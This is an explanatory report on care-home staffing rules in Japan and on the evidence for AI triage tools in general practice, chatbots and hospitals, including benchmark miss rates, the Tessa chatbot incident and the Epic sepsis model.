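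A safety committee that includes care workers oversees this. It has to consider whether the most vulnerable residents still need scheduled rounds, look for times of day when staff are overloaded, and study accidents and near misses caused by the devices. The home must also check the equipment daily, train staff regularly, and have people who can reach the building within about 30 minutes in an emergency.

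The home then tries out the new arrangements for at least three months and compares results from before and after.

| What the home measures | Who takes part | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time spent on direct care, over five days | All care workers | An increase |
| Wellbeing, daily functioning and cognition | All residents | No decline |
| Monthly working hours and overtime | All care workers | A decrease |
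| Stress and motivation | All care workers | No worsening |

During the trial, the home must still meet the ordinary staffing ratio. A 60-resident home testing a team of 18 needs 20 workers, with the equivalent of two on standby in the building in case the others cannot cope. This is a sensible way to test a risky change, but it excludes the homes with the worst shortages. A home of the same size with 17 workers would have to hire three more before it could start the trial.

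If the results are good enough, the home files them with its local authority, which informs the ministry. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the home must repeat the measurements every year. 厚生労働省's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, a draft revised after comments from the ministry's fee council, also bars a home from going below the staffing level it tested. For example, a home that passes with 19 workers cannot drop to 18 without another trial.

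The measurements include no pass mark for falls, even though it is uncertain whether sensors prevent them. A home can also raise the share of staff time spent on direct care without giving each resident more care. If 20 workers each work 40 hours a week and spend half that time on direct care, residents get 400 hours of care a week. If the home has 18 workers who spend 52% of their time on direct care, it passes this test, but residents get only 374 hours. The share would have to reach almost 56% to keep the total the same.

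Something similar seems to have happened in a ministry trial in fiscal 2024. In six assisted-living homes, each worker's direct care time rose from 234 to 251 minutes per eight-hour day, and the ministry concluded that the quality of care had stayed the same or improved. But the average number of residents per worker also rose, from about 2.7 to 2.9, so direct care per resident went from roughly 88 minutes to 86. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the extra time mostly made up for having fewer workers.

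### The productivity add-on

The productivity add-on also dates from 2024, but it does not let homes go below the basic ratio. It has two levels, which the health ministry sets out in its June 2026 slides. A unit is worth about 10 yen.

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment per resident | 10 units | 100 units |
| Equipment | Monitoring devices, intercoms or record software | All three, with a monitoring device in every room |
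| Results required before claiming | None | Wellbeing and functioning no worse, shorter hours, no less paid leave |
| Yearly report to the ministry | Wellbeing and functioning, hours, leave | The same, plus stress and a time study |
| Share of facilities claiming in August 2025 | 22.1% | 2.7% |

Both levels also require a safety committee. A home with 60 residents receives about 60,000 yen a month at the higher level and about 6,000 at the lower, so moving up brings in an extra 648,000 yen a year. Sensors for 60 rooms cost 9 million yen at the median price of 150,000 yen each. If a grant covered three-quarters of that, a home with no sensors would need about three and a half years to recover the rest. This estimate excludes intercoms, maintenance and the staff time spent on surveys.

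In the health ministry's survey summary, 37.8% of homes on the lower level said the work was too much for the payment. At one small nursing home, staff logged each task on a phone for a two-week time study. They forgot to make entries when they were busy, and worried that residents would think they were playing with their phones. A health facility questioned whether every bed needed a sensor.

The lower level may spread for reasons that have little to do with sensors. The health ministry's plan for the 2026 fee revision adds 7,000 yen a month to care workers' pay at providers that work on productivity or cooperate with other providers. Another health facility told the ministry that it wanted to claim the lower level because doing so counted towards the conditions for a pay supplement.

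### What homes changed

Among 2,705 facilities using monitoring devices, 35.8% had made night rounds less often and 40.4% had replaced scheduled rounds with visits based on each resident's condition. Facilities could give more than one answer. Only 3.3% had cut night staff, and a quarter had not changed their rounds.

One in five facilities (540) no longer made scheduled rounds even for residents who needed visits at night. Staff instead went to a resident's room when, for instance, a sensor responded. Far fewer facilities use the lower night minimum or the exception, so at least 340 of the 540 must have stopped these rounds without using either. A home must meet strict tests to remove two workers from the roster under the exception, but it can stop scheduled night rounds without meeting them.

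Partial coverage adds to the risk, and it is common. Only 32.9% of facilities with monitoring devices said they had enough for every resident. A home with sensors in half its rooms still needs to do rounds in the other half, and a tired worker has to remember which rooms those are. One nursing home handled this by ending monitoring visits only in units with a sensor at every bed.

Very few homes use the exception. Only eight appear in the ministry's staffing data for fiscal 2024. At the end of November 2025 the ministry counted nine, run by three operators. By mid-January 2026 local authorities had reported 27, about 0.4% of assisted-living homes.

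The eight homes averaged 1.3 hours of overtime per worker a month, compared with 4.0 in facilities on the higher level of the add-on. The ministry warns that eight homes are too few to conclude much. Homes also had to reduce overtime to qualify, so the difference partly reflects how they were selected.

The ministry interviewed six homes using the exception. One cut its night team from three to two and added a worker in the morning, when there is more to do. Its manager said staff still seemed uneasy about the nights. The manager also said some had become so focused on efficiency that they spent less time with residents. Another home introduced eight-hour night shifts alongside its 16-hour ones, which gave workers time to nap, but it could not cover absences. At a third, which had cut one post, staff asked how they would cope if something went wrong.

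Five of the six gave their staffing levels, which ranged from 2.9 to 3.25 residents per worker. For 60 residents, that would be 18.5 to 20.7 workers. None had used the full allowance, and one still had more staff than the ordinary minimum.

### Did the committees work?

The committee reaches more homes than any other safeguard because it is becoming compulsory for all residential and overnight services, whether or not they use the exception. Until 31 March 2027, homes only have to try to set one up, but after that they must have one, according to guidance from Shizuoka City.

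By autumn 2025, 75.0% of these services had a committee. The true figure is probably lower, because the ministry's sample over-represents providers that claim the productivity add-on, which requires a committee. Across all types of care, 42.1% of providers without a committee blamed staff workload, and 36.1% said they lacked information.

Committees do not always work well. One health facility opened its meetings to care workers, but they were often too busy to attend. Of the providers with committees, 60.1% said they could now work on productivity and better ways of working, and 13.1% had seen no benefit so far. The ministry did not include fewer accidents among the survey's answer options, so the results provide little evidence about whether committees make residents safer.

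### Why so few homes use the exception

The conditions may have protected residents by keeping out homes that could not safely manage with fewer staff, or they may have been so burdensome that capable homes did not apply. The ministry asked 479 assisted-living homes why they had not applied and let each give more than one reason.

| Reason for not applying | Share of homes |
|---|---|
| Hard to use several kinds of technology | 39.0% |
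| Not considering the lower staffing level | 38.2% |
| Hard to show effects on care quality and workload | 27.3% |
| Hard to divide up work among staff | 16.3% |
| Hard to work out the necessary safety measures | 15.2% |

The burdensome procedure clearly put some homes off, but a simpler one would not have persuaded the many homes that had no wish to cut staff. Their lack of interest is unsurprising, since the average assisted-living home already has more staff than the required minimum.

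There is less evidence that the tests themselves stopped unsafe cuts. The ministry counts only successful applications, so its total leaves out homes that tried a smaller team and gave up. Under a similar rule, homes can earn a bonus for employing one certified care worker for every six residents, or every seven if they use technology and complete a three-month trial. Of 850 homes that kept to the stricter ratio, only 11 said they had tried the change and failed to confirm its benefits. Almost half did not intend to cut staff, and 43.5% said the equipment cost too much. If the exception works the same way, it mostly deters homes before they test anything.

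The time study takes a lot of work but provides little information about safety. The committee already has to study accidents, so requiring a home to report its fall and injury rates would probably take less effort than the time study and give the authorities more information about safety.

The 2024 fee review called for checks on whether homes using the exception were maintaining safety, care quality and working conditions, according to the health ministry's survey plan. Two years later, the ministry's evidence is mainly the eight staffing reports and six interviews, neither of which gives fall rates. Managers relayed the workers' concerns in the interviews. The study's nine-member panel included five people from operators' associations but nobody from a union or a residents' group.

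### Proposals for the 2027 fee revision

Operators are pressing for more leeway when they lose staff. A provider that falls below its minimum can lose 30% of its fees, and a health ministry paper from March 2026 includes complaints that this could bankrupt homes that are trying to recruit. The paper also includes one request for a grace period of three or four months. This would help homes that have too few staff to attempt the trial for the exception, but their residents would have fewer workers without any of the tests that the exception requires.

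The Liberal Democratic Party's care committee argued in May 2026 that about 40% of providers were losing money and that higher productivity was essential to sustain care. The government has also considered extending the exception to other types of home. In 2023 the ministry suggested it could extend it before the next fee revision if national trials went well, and its fiscal 2024 trials included a special nursing home. As of December 2025 the exception still covered only assisted-living homes.

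The ministry's long-term target would require much larger changes. It wants staffing levels across special nursing homes, health facilities and assisted-living homes to loosen from their 2023 level by 1.3% in 2026, 8.1% in 2029 and 33.2% in 2040. If every type of home increased its residents per worker by 33.2%, special nursing homes would go from 2.0 to about 2.7 and still meet the ordinary minimum. Assisted-living homes would go from 2.6 to about 3.5, so a home with 60 residents would have just over 17 workers, fewer than even the exception allows.

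## How well tested is AI that sorts patients before they see a clinician?

Developers and researchers have tested AI triage on many written cases and old records, but very few studies have followed real general-practice patients to see whom the software wrongly sent away. Such errors are harder to notice than a fall missed by a sensor in a nursing home, where staff are in the building, because a patient who follows advice to rest at home may have no further contact with the health service until she gets worse.

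### How the software decides

The patient usually starts on a website or app, where she describes her problem or picks it from a list. The software asks follow-up questions and assigns an urgency, such as self-care, a routine appointment, same-day assessment or emergency care. It may then book an appointment, send her to a pharmacy or emergency department, or reassure her with self-care advice. Some systems put her request in a queue for staff, with a suggested priority. That is safer because someone at the practice still reads what she wrote, although a low priority can mean they read it later.

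The simplest tools use fixed rules written by clinicians. If a patient reports chest pain and breathlessness, for example, the tool stops and displays advice to call an ambulance. Testers can check every path, and the same answers always produce the same result. But a patient who thinks her heart attack is indigestion may never reach the questions about chest pain.

A trained risk model learns from past requests that staff labelled as urgent or not urgent. It gives each new request a score, and requests above a threshold go to the top of the list. The model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also learn the staff's mistakes. If staff often underrated heart symptoms in women, the model will probably do the same.

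Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can read free text, choose their own questions and reply in prose. They cope well with misspellings and unusual descriptions, but a small change in wording can change their advice. Developers can limit this by combining the models with rules. The system in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) uses a language model to pick one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and work through it. In simulated conversations, the right chart was among its top three choices 95% of the time, and it followed charts correctly 99% of the time. Real patients may give vaguer answers, which could lead to the wrong advice even if the system follows the chart perfectly.

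English practices use several kinds of product. eConsult relies on questionnaires with fixed warning signs, PATCHS uses trained models to flag urgent requests, and Rapid Health's Smart Triage can offer a patient an appointment before staff have read the request. Many other online request forms contain no AI.

### Online requests and the NHS App

Patients in England sent general practices about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026). Part of the growth reflects a rule that has required practices since 1 October 2025 to accept online requests throughout their core opening hours.

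Patients' experience of these systems depends on their design. Ge and Clarke (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*, analysed a patient survey from 2,593 practices using one of two systems. At practices where patients used the system with longer forms heavily, the odds of a patient reporting a good overall experience were 20% lower than at practices where they used it little. Heavy use of the other system, which had a short free-text form, was associated with a better experience. The survey did not measure safety, but it suggests that one product's results may not apply to another.

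NHS England is adding an AI triage tool, My NHS GP, to the NHS App, which patients already use to book appointments and order prescriptions. The tool asks patients tailored questions, then directs them to a service or passes the information to a clinician. In March 2026, NHS England's digital products director, Liz Clow, defended the tool by saying "the money isn't there" to meet demand in the old ways (Pulse, *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*).

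The tool is part of a £10 billion technology programme over three years, and the government could have spent some of that money on staff. pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* adds that, according to a report leaked in May, AI would let the NHS save money by lowering its recruitment targets. If the NHS did that now, it would give up posts before anyone has measured how often the tool misses urgent cases.

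Clow and Hope write in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that 40% of people who go to a general practitioner (GP) or an emergency department could be served effectively elsewhere. The tool can free those appointments only by steering people away from them, and a mistake is hardest to detect when a patient has been steered away.

The published results come from one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and satisfaction held steady. A shorter queue is a benefit, since the morning rush for appointments favours people who can ring at eight o'clock over people who are seriously ill. But the queue would shrink just as much if the tool sent callers to the wrong service. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI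 triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether phone calls had simply become online requests, or whether the practice had less work overall.

In July 2026 NHS England said that more than 200,000 patients would get the tool within a year and all App users by April 2028. The target still stood in October, when *NHS AI Triage Deployment Will Affect Millions* (Pkhakadze, 2026) described the details of clinical validation and equity safeguards as unclear. Patients can still contact their practice in other ways, and many may prefer to, since only 49% of respondents to a Health Foundation survey said they would use the tool.

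The expansion could provide the missing evidence. English practices have about 64 million registered patients, and at the October 2025 rate of online requests per patient, 200,000 patients would send about 26,000 a month. If one in 50 is urgent and all go through the tool, it would handle about 520 urgent cases a month. Researchers would need roughly 1,800 urgent cases to estimate a miss rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, which could take four months. They would have to link requests to later emergency visits and hospital records to find the urgent cases the tool missed. If NHS England also chose at random which practices got the tool first, the others would provide a comparison group. A University of Oxford team is already evaluating AI triage in the NHS, mainly in general practice, and plans to advise on how to design and monitor it.

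### Has anyone tested it on real general-practice patients?

Alamoudi and colleagues report that none of 22 published studies evaluated AI triage using real patient data from routine general practice. They took the 22 from an earlier review by Abualruz and colleagues, rather than searching for studies themselves, and sorted them by setting. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and three were primary-care studies based on written cases or interviews.

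The count therefore leaves out anything that the earlier review missed or that appeared after it. The article cites a possible exception, a machine-learning model that sorted patients with respiratory symptoms in Icelandic community clinics. JMIR Publications' *Beyond Shiny Toys* (2026) overstates the finding as "0% of published data". More accurately, such studies are very rare, and the review found none.

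Google has tested a language model called AMIE with real primary-care patients, although not for triage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients described their problem to AMIE by text before an urgent appointment at an academic medical centre, while a physician supervised live. Clinicians rated its communication highly. Only two patients (2%) did not go on to their appointment, so the study tested how well AMIE takes a history, not whether it can safely send people elsewhere. About 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems, and many needed help with the technology, so more patients would probably fail to finish with an unsupervised app.

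Alamoudi and colleagues also found that few studies gave separate results by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation. In their invented example, a tool catches 455 of 550 urgent cases overall, a sensitivity of 83%, but it catches 90% of cases among white patients in the least deprived areas and only 69% among ethnic-minority patients in the most deprived ones. Someone who struggles to describe symptoms in English may be more likely to get the wrong advice and less likely to complain about it.

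### Why good results on written cases can mislead

A written case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, but a real patient may not know which facts matter. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined this problem in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios, then named a likely condition and chose a level of care. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever source they normally would.

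When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) also cites this contrast. The gap was smaller for triage. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on their own, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases. On both measures, people with a language model did no better than the control group.

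The participants often left out important details, and the models' replies often mixed good and bad suggestions. The three models date from 2024 and newer ones are far more capable, but even an excellent model cannot consider a symptom the patient has not mentioned unless it asks.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models ask patients for missing information. They gave three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, four cases that began with a vague message. In one, a patient wrote that she was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. She turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped her insulin, which suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. All three models began with home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

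Across the four scripted cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that to zero, but only one of the three models then immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The models were better at correcting dangerous plans, such as going to sleep with these symptoms, which they did 8 of 9 times without the instruction and all 9 times with it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often models give the wrong advice, but they show how a model with extensive medical knowledge can still do so.

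### How often do 2026 models miss urgent cases?

The best-known figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which found that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

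Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 52% came from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. They gave the same four cases to six general-purpose models, which under-triaged 17% of the time with the original multiple-choice instructions, 21% when they answered a patient-style message with a single letter, and 50% when they answered it in prose.

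Many of the prose answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, her blood sugar was high. The graders scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as a miss. A physician reviewed a sample of the prose answers to all 60 cases and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people. But the researchers did not test that product, so their results do not show that it is safe either.

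*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) used many more cases and revealed the patient's information in stages. It tested 11 models at 269 points in these cases, and the patient needed urgent care at 51 of those points. Each model answered once with no instructions and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | Other cases wrongly rated urgent, with instruction |
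|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 6.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 56.9% | 0.5% |

With only 51 urgent cases, one extra miss raises a model's miss rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A limit on answer length may also have cut off some advice. But the instruction clearly did not make every model safer, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed more urgent cases than any other model. Even with the instruction, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have.

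GPT-5.5 had the lowest miss rate with the instruction, but it also raised the most false alarms. Suppose a practice receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are urgent. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would miss about two of the 20 and mark about 180 requests as urgent, 162 of them wrongly. Staff would have to work through nine false alarms for each correct alert.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so miss rates may well have fallen. None of the tests compared the models with the receptionists and GPs who sort requests now.

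### Two mental health chatbots

General-purpose chatbots did better on written psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Of all the chatbots' errors, 97% were recommendations that were too urgent.

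The messages made the task easier than it would be in practice. They had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, while someone in a crisis might type one line. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so a service could not have caught them by sending only the uncertain cases to a clinician.

Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the British company Limbic, has been used with many real patients. It helps people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England. The chatbot asks about symptoms and risk, uses trained models to suggest the likely problem, and passes the information to a clinician, who assesses the patient. In 2023 it was certified in the UK as a Class IIa medical device, which requires an outside body to check the maker's evidence.

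A 2024 study by Johanna Habicht and colleagues, several of whom worked for Limbic, covered 129,400 people who referred themselves to 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at matched services that used other methods, such as web forms. Some groups that are less likely to get treatment had larger increases, including Black patients (40%) and Asian patients (39%).

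This is good evidence that the chatbot can bring more people into treatment, although services chose whether to use it and may have differed in other ways. It does not show how often the chatbot misjudges risk. Extra referrals could also lengthen waits if the service does not add therapists. But a clinician assesses the patients afterwards and has a good chance of catching an error, provided the patient completes the referral and the appointment comes soon enough.

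Tessa, a US chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, gave harmful advice even though it had been tested in a randomised trial. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues designed it with scripted replies based on an established programme. In their 2022 trial of 700 women at high risk, concern about weight and shape fell more among those who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In spring 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, whose staff had recently unionised. It said the helpline faced growing demand and legal risk, and that Tessa was not a replacement for it. Helpline workers feared callers would be left with a chatbot. Tessa had been tested as a programme to prevent eating disorders, not to help people who already had one.

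In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted its replies. They included advice to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which could easily worsen an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew the chatbot within days. The trial had tested a scripted version, but Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added generative AI. NEDA said it had not agreed to the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract allowed it.

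NEDA's chief executive said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before the charity saw this kind of advice. Maxwell recognised the advice as dangerous and made it public, but someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have followed it.

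## How have AI triage and risk scores performed in hospitals?

A wrong AI rating is usually less dangerous in an emergency department than at home, because nurses can see the patient and overrule it. Many hospital tools perform well when tested on stored records, but few well-designed trials have measured what happens to patients. One score that hundreds of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

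### How staff assign urgency, and where AI comes in

A triage nurse, or in some hospitals a doctor, asks what is wrong, measures vital signs and usually puts the patient in one of five categories. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) lists the target waiting times for Hong Kong's public hospitals. Staff should treat category 1 patients at once, and those in categories 2 to 5 within 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes respectively. A patient wrongly put in category 4 instead of 3 may wait 90 minutes longer. With the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in the United States, the nurse also considers how many tests and treatments the patient is likely to need.

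Triage can continue after the first decision. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study of three Danish departments, describes it as a changing process that staff negotiate among themselves. A tool that assigns one category when a patient arrives covers only part of that process.

AI can suggest a triage category to the nurse, or predict who will need admission so that staff can look for a bed early. Other models monitor patients' records after triage and alert staff when a patient may be deteriorating.

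People who develop these tools often cite pressure on hospitals. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, mention rising patient numbers and staffing problems. Levin (2026) makes an economic case for AI in US emergency departments, where demand far exceeds supply. He founded the company behind the TriageGO tool, which the diagnostics business Beckman Coulter bought, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*.

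### Language models on stored records

Most of the 2026 studies gave language models old triage notes and compared their ratings with those of staff. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Errors count in proportion to the square of their size, so a rating four levels off counts 16 times as much as a rating one level off.

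In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital. The models' agreement with the hospital's physicians ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. GPT-5 in its instant mode performed worst and identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians had admitted.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used 16,107 cases at a German hospital and found a wider range of agreement, from 0.18 to 0.75. Only instructions that led the model through the triage method step by step produced the top score, and they seemed to matter more than the choice of model. When the researchers repeated the test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a nurse who asked twice could get two different ratings for the same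 patient.

Kappa can hide the most dangerous errors, because it counts moving a patient from level 1 to level 2 the same as moving one from level 4 to level 5. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of five models, Gemini-3-Flash had the best agreement with human triage (0.60) but put 78% of level 1 patients, who need resuscitation, in level 2. A nurse would recognise most of these patients on sight, so the error matters much more if a department lets software sort patients by itself. In the same audit, changing only a patient's gender altered the rating in more than 5% of cases for every model, and in 44% for one.

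Nedos and colleagues found that the models tended to rate patients as too urgent, which seems to contradict the audit. Both results make sense if models overuse the middle of the scale, rating the sickest patients as less urgent than they are and the least sick as more urgent. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in six models, whose ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3.

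The best result came from Hong Kong, where Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 the local triage guidelines and similar past cases to consult. Its agreement with a panel of senior nurses was 0.90, about as high as the nurses' agreement with each other, and it under-triaged only 3 of 236 patients. Of the 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the system had flagged 124, while the nurses on duty had flagged 117. This is evidence that AI could catch patients whom a working nurse misses, though the advantage was only seven patients at one hospital.

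Stored notes have the same weakness as written cases, since a nurse has already picked out the facts that matter. Srirag and colleagues tested six models without that help by showing them conversations between a nurse and a patient a few lines at a time. Agreement, which had ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 on completed records, fell for every model and did not recover as the conversation went on.

The models' ratings seemed fixed once the patient had stated their main complaint. Deleting the opening lines of a conversation changed the ratings, but deleting later lines made almost no difference. When prompted, the models could identify warning signs in the rest of the conversation, but they did not use them to correct the rating. In another test, with 50 conversations, the models and three emergency clinicians could choose when to give a rating. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored at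 least 0.89, while the best model scored 0.30.

Language models wrote most of these conversations and clinicians wrote the rest, so the size of the gap may differ with real patients. The main tests also ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off, although switching it on helped only one small model slightly. Newer models may do better. But most published scores come from notes, and a hospital that wants to replace a triage nurse needs evidence from conversations.

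### What happened in live use

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the models had a combined AUC (area under the curve) of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The reviewers estimated that such tools might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, while causing 45 to 120 extra false alarms. That benefit would be well worth the extra false alarms, but it is a projection, and the reviewers warn that a good AUC does not show that patients do better.

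A Swedish trial tested AI during a shortage of ambulances rather than staff. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,245 occasions when at least two patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. On a randomly chosen half of these occasions, the dispatcher saw which patient the model ranked as most at risk. The dispatcher still consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding where to send the ambulance.

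With the model, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it. The researchers judged sickness by the vital signs that ambulance crews measured on arrival. The trial could not rule out an effect close to zero, partly because it ended before reaching its planned 1,500 occasions. It ended early so that one researcher could include it in a doctoral thesis.

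The trial used a dispatcher working under the same shortage as its comparison, which is the right one for this decision. It was also a fairly safe place to start, because nurses had already decided that every patient needed an ambulance but not an emergency response. A mistake by the model could delay an ambulance but not prevent one from being sent.

Doctors do not always change their decisions when they see a risk score. In a Dutch trial with 1,303 emergency patients, reported by ReachMD, doctors could see an AI estimate of the risk of death for about half of the patients. The doctors rarely changed their plans after seeing it, and admissions, length of stay and intensive care use were similar in the two groups. They saw the score only after they had fully assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. This protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without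 adequate checking, but it also means the score can add little to the decision.

Clinicians may stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department pilot in which the system caused no safety problems, but use fell steadily over four weeks. Busy staff would probably have kept using it if it had saved them much time.

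One study reports fewer deaths with AI triage, but its results deserve very little weight. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital whom nurses triaged with either AI software or one of two standard methods. It reports average waits of 15 minutes with the software and 25 or 35 minutes with the standard methods. The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs, whom triage most needs to identify, and received ethics approval seven months after the hospital had collected the data. The published error rates also don't fit the sample size. Reviewers reportedly found errors in 0.93% of 300 sampled records, which would be 2.8 records.

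A hospital may be able to cut delays without running AI when patients arrive. Researchers with Mayo Clinic Arizona used predictions and a mathematical model of patient flow to design a simple decision tree that staff could follow without new software. In a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients, the average stay fell by 11 minutes and return visits within three days did not rise, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding*.

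### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that used data in those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had it before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021.

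They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays. The table converts their counts to a rate per 1,000 stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33%, a positive predictive value of 12% and an AUC of 0.63 (figures also given in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each one who had sepsis.

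Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital must before using it, and that each hospital should choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. Epic was right that the threshold affects this balance, but changing it cannot raise the AUC.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the sepsis model elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor was probably one problem, because doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

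Convenience probably explains the model's spread at least as well as a shortage of staff. Hospitals already had the record system, so they could add the model without buying a separate product or connecting one to their data. Treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so even fully staffed hospitals had a reason to want the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered hospitals financial incentives to adopt its algorithms. A shortage may have made automatic monitoring more attractive, but nobody seems to have shown that understaffed hospitals adopted the model sooner.

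Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

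| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

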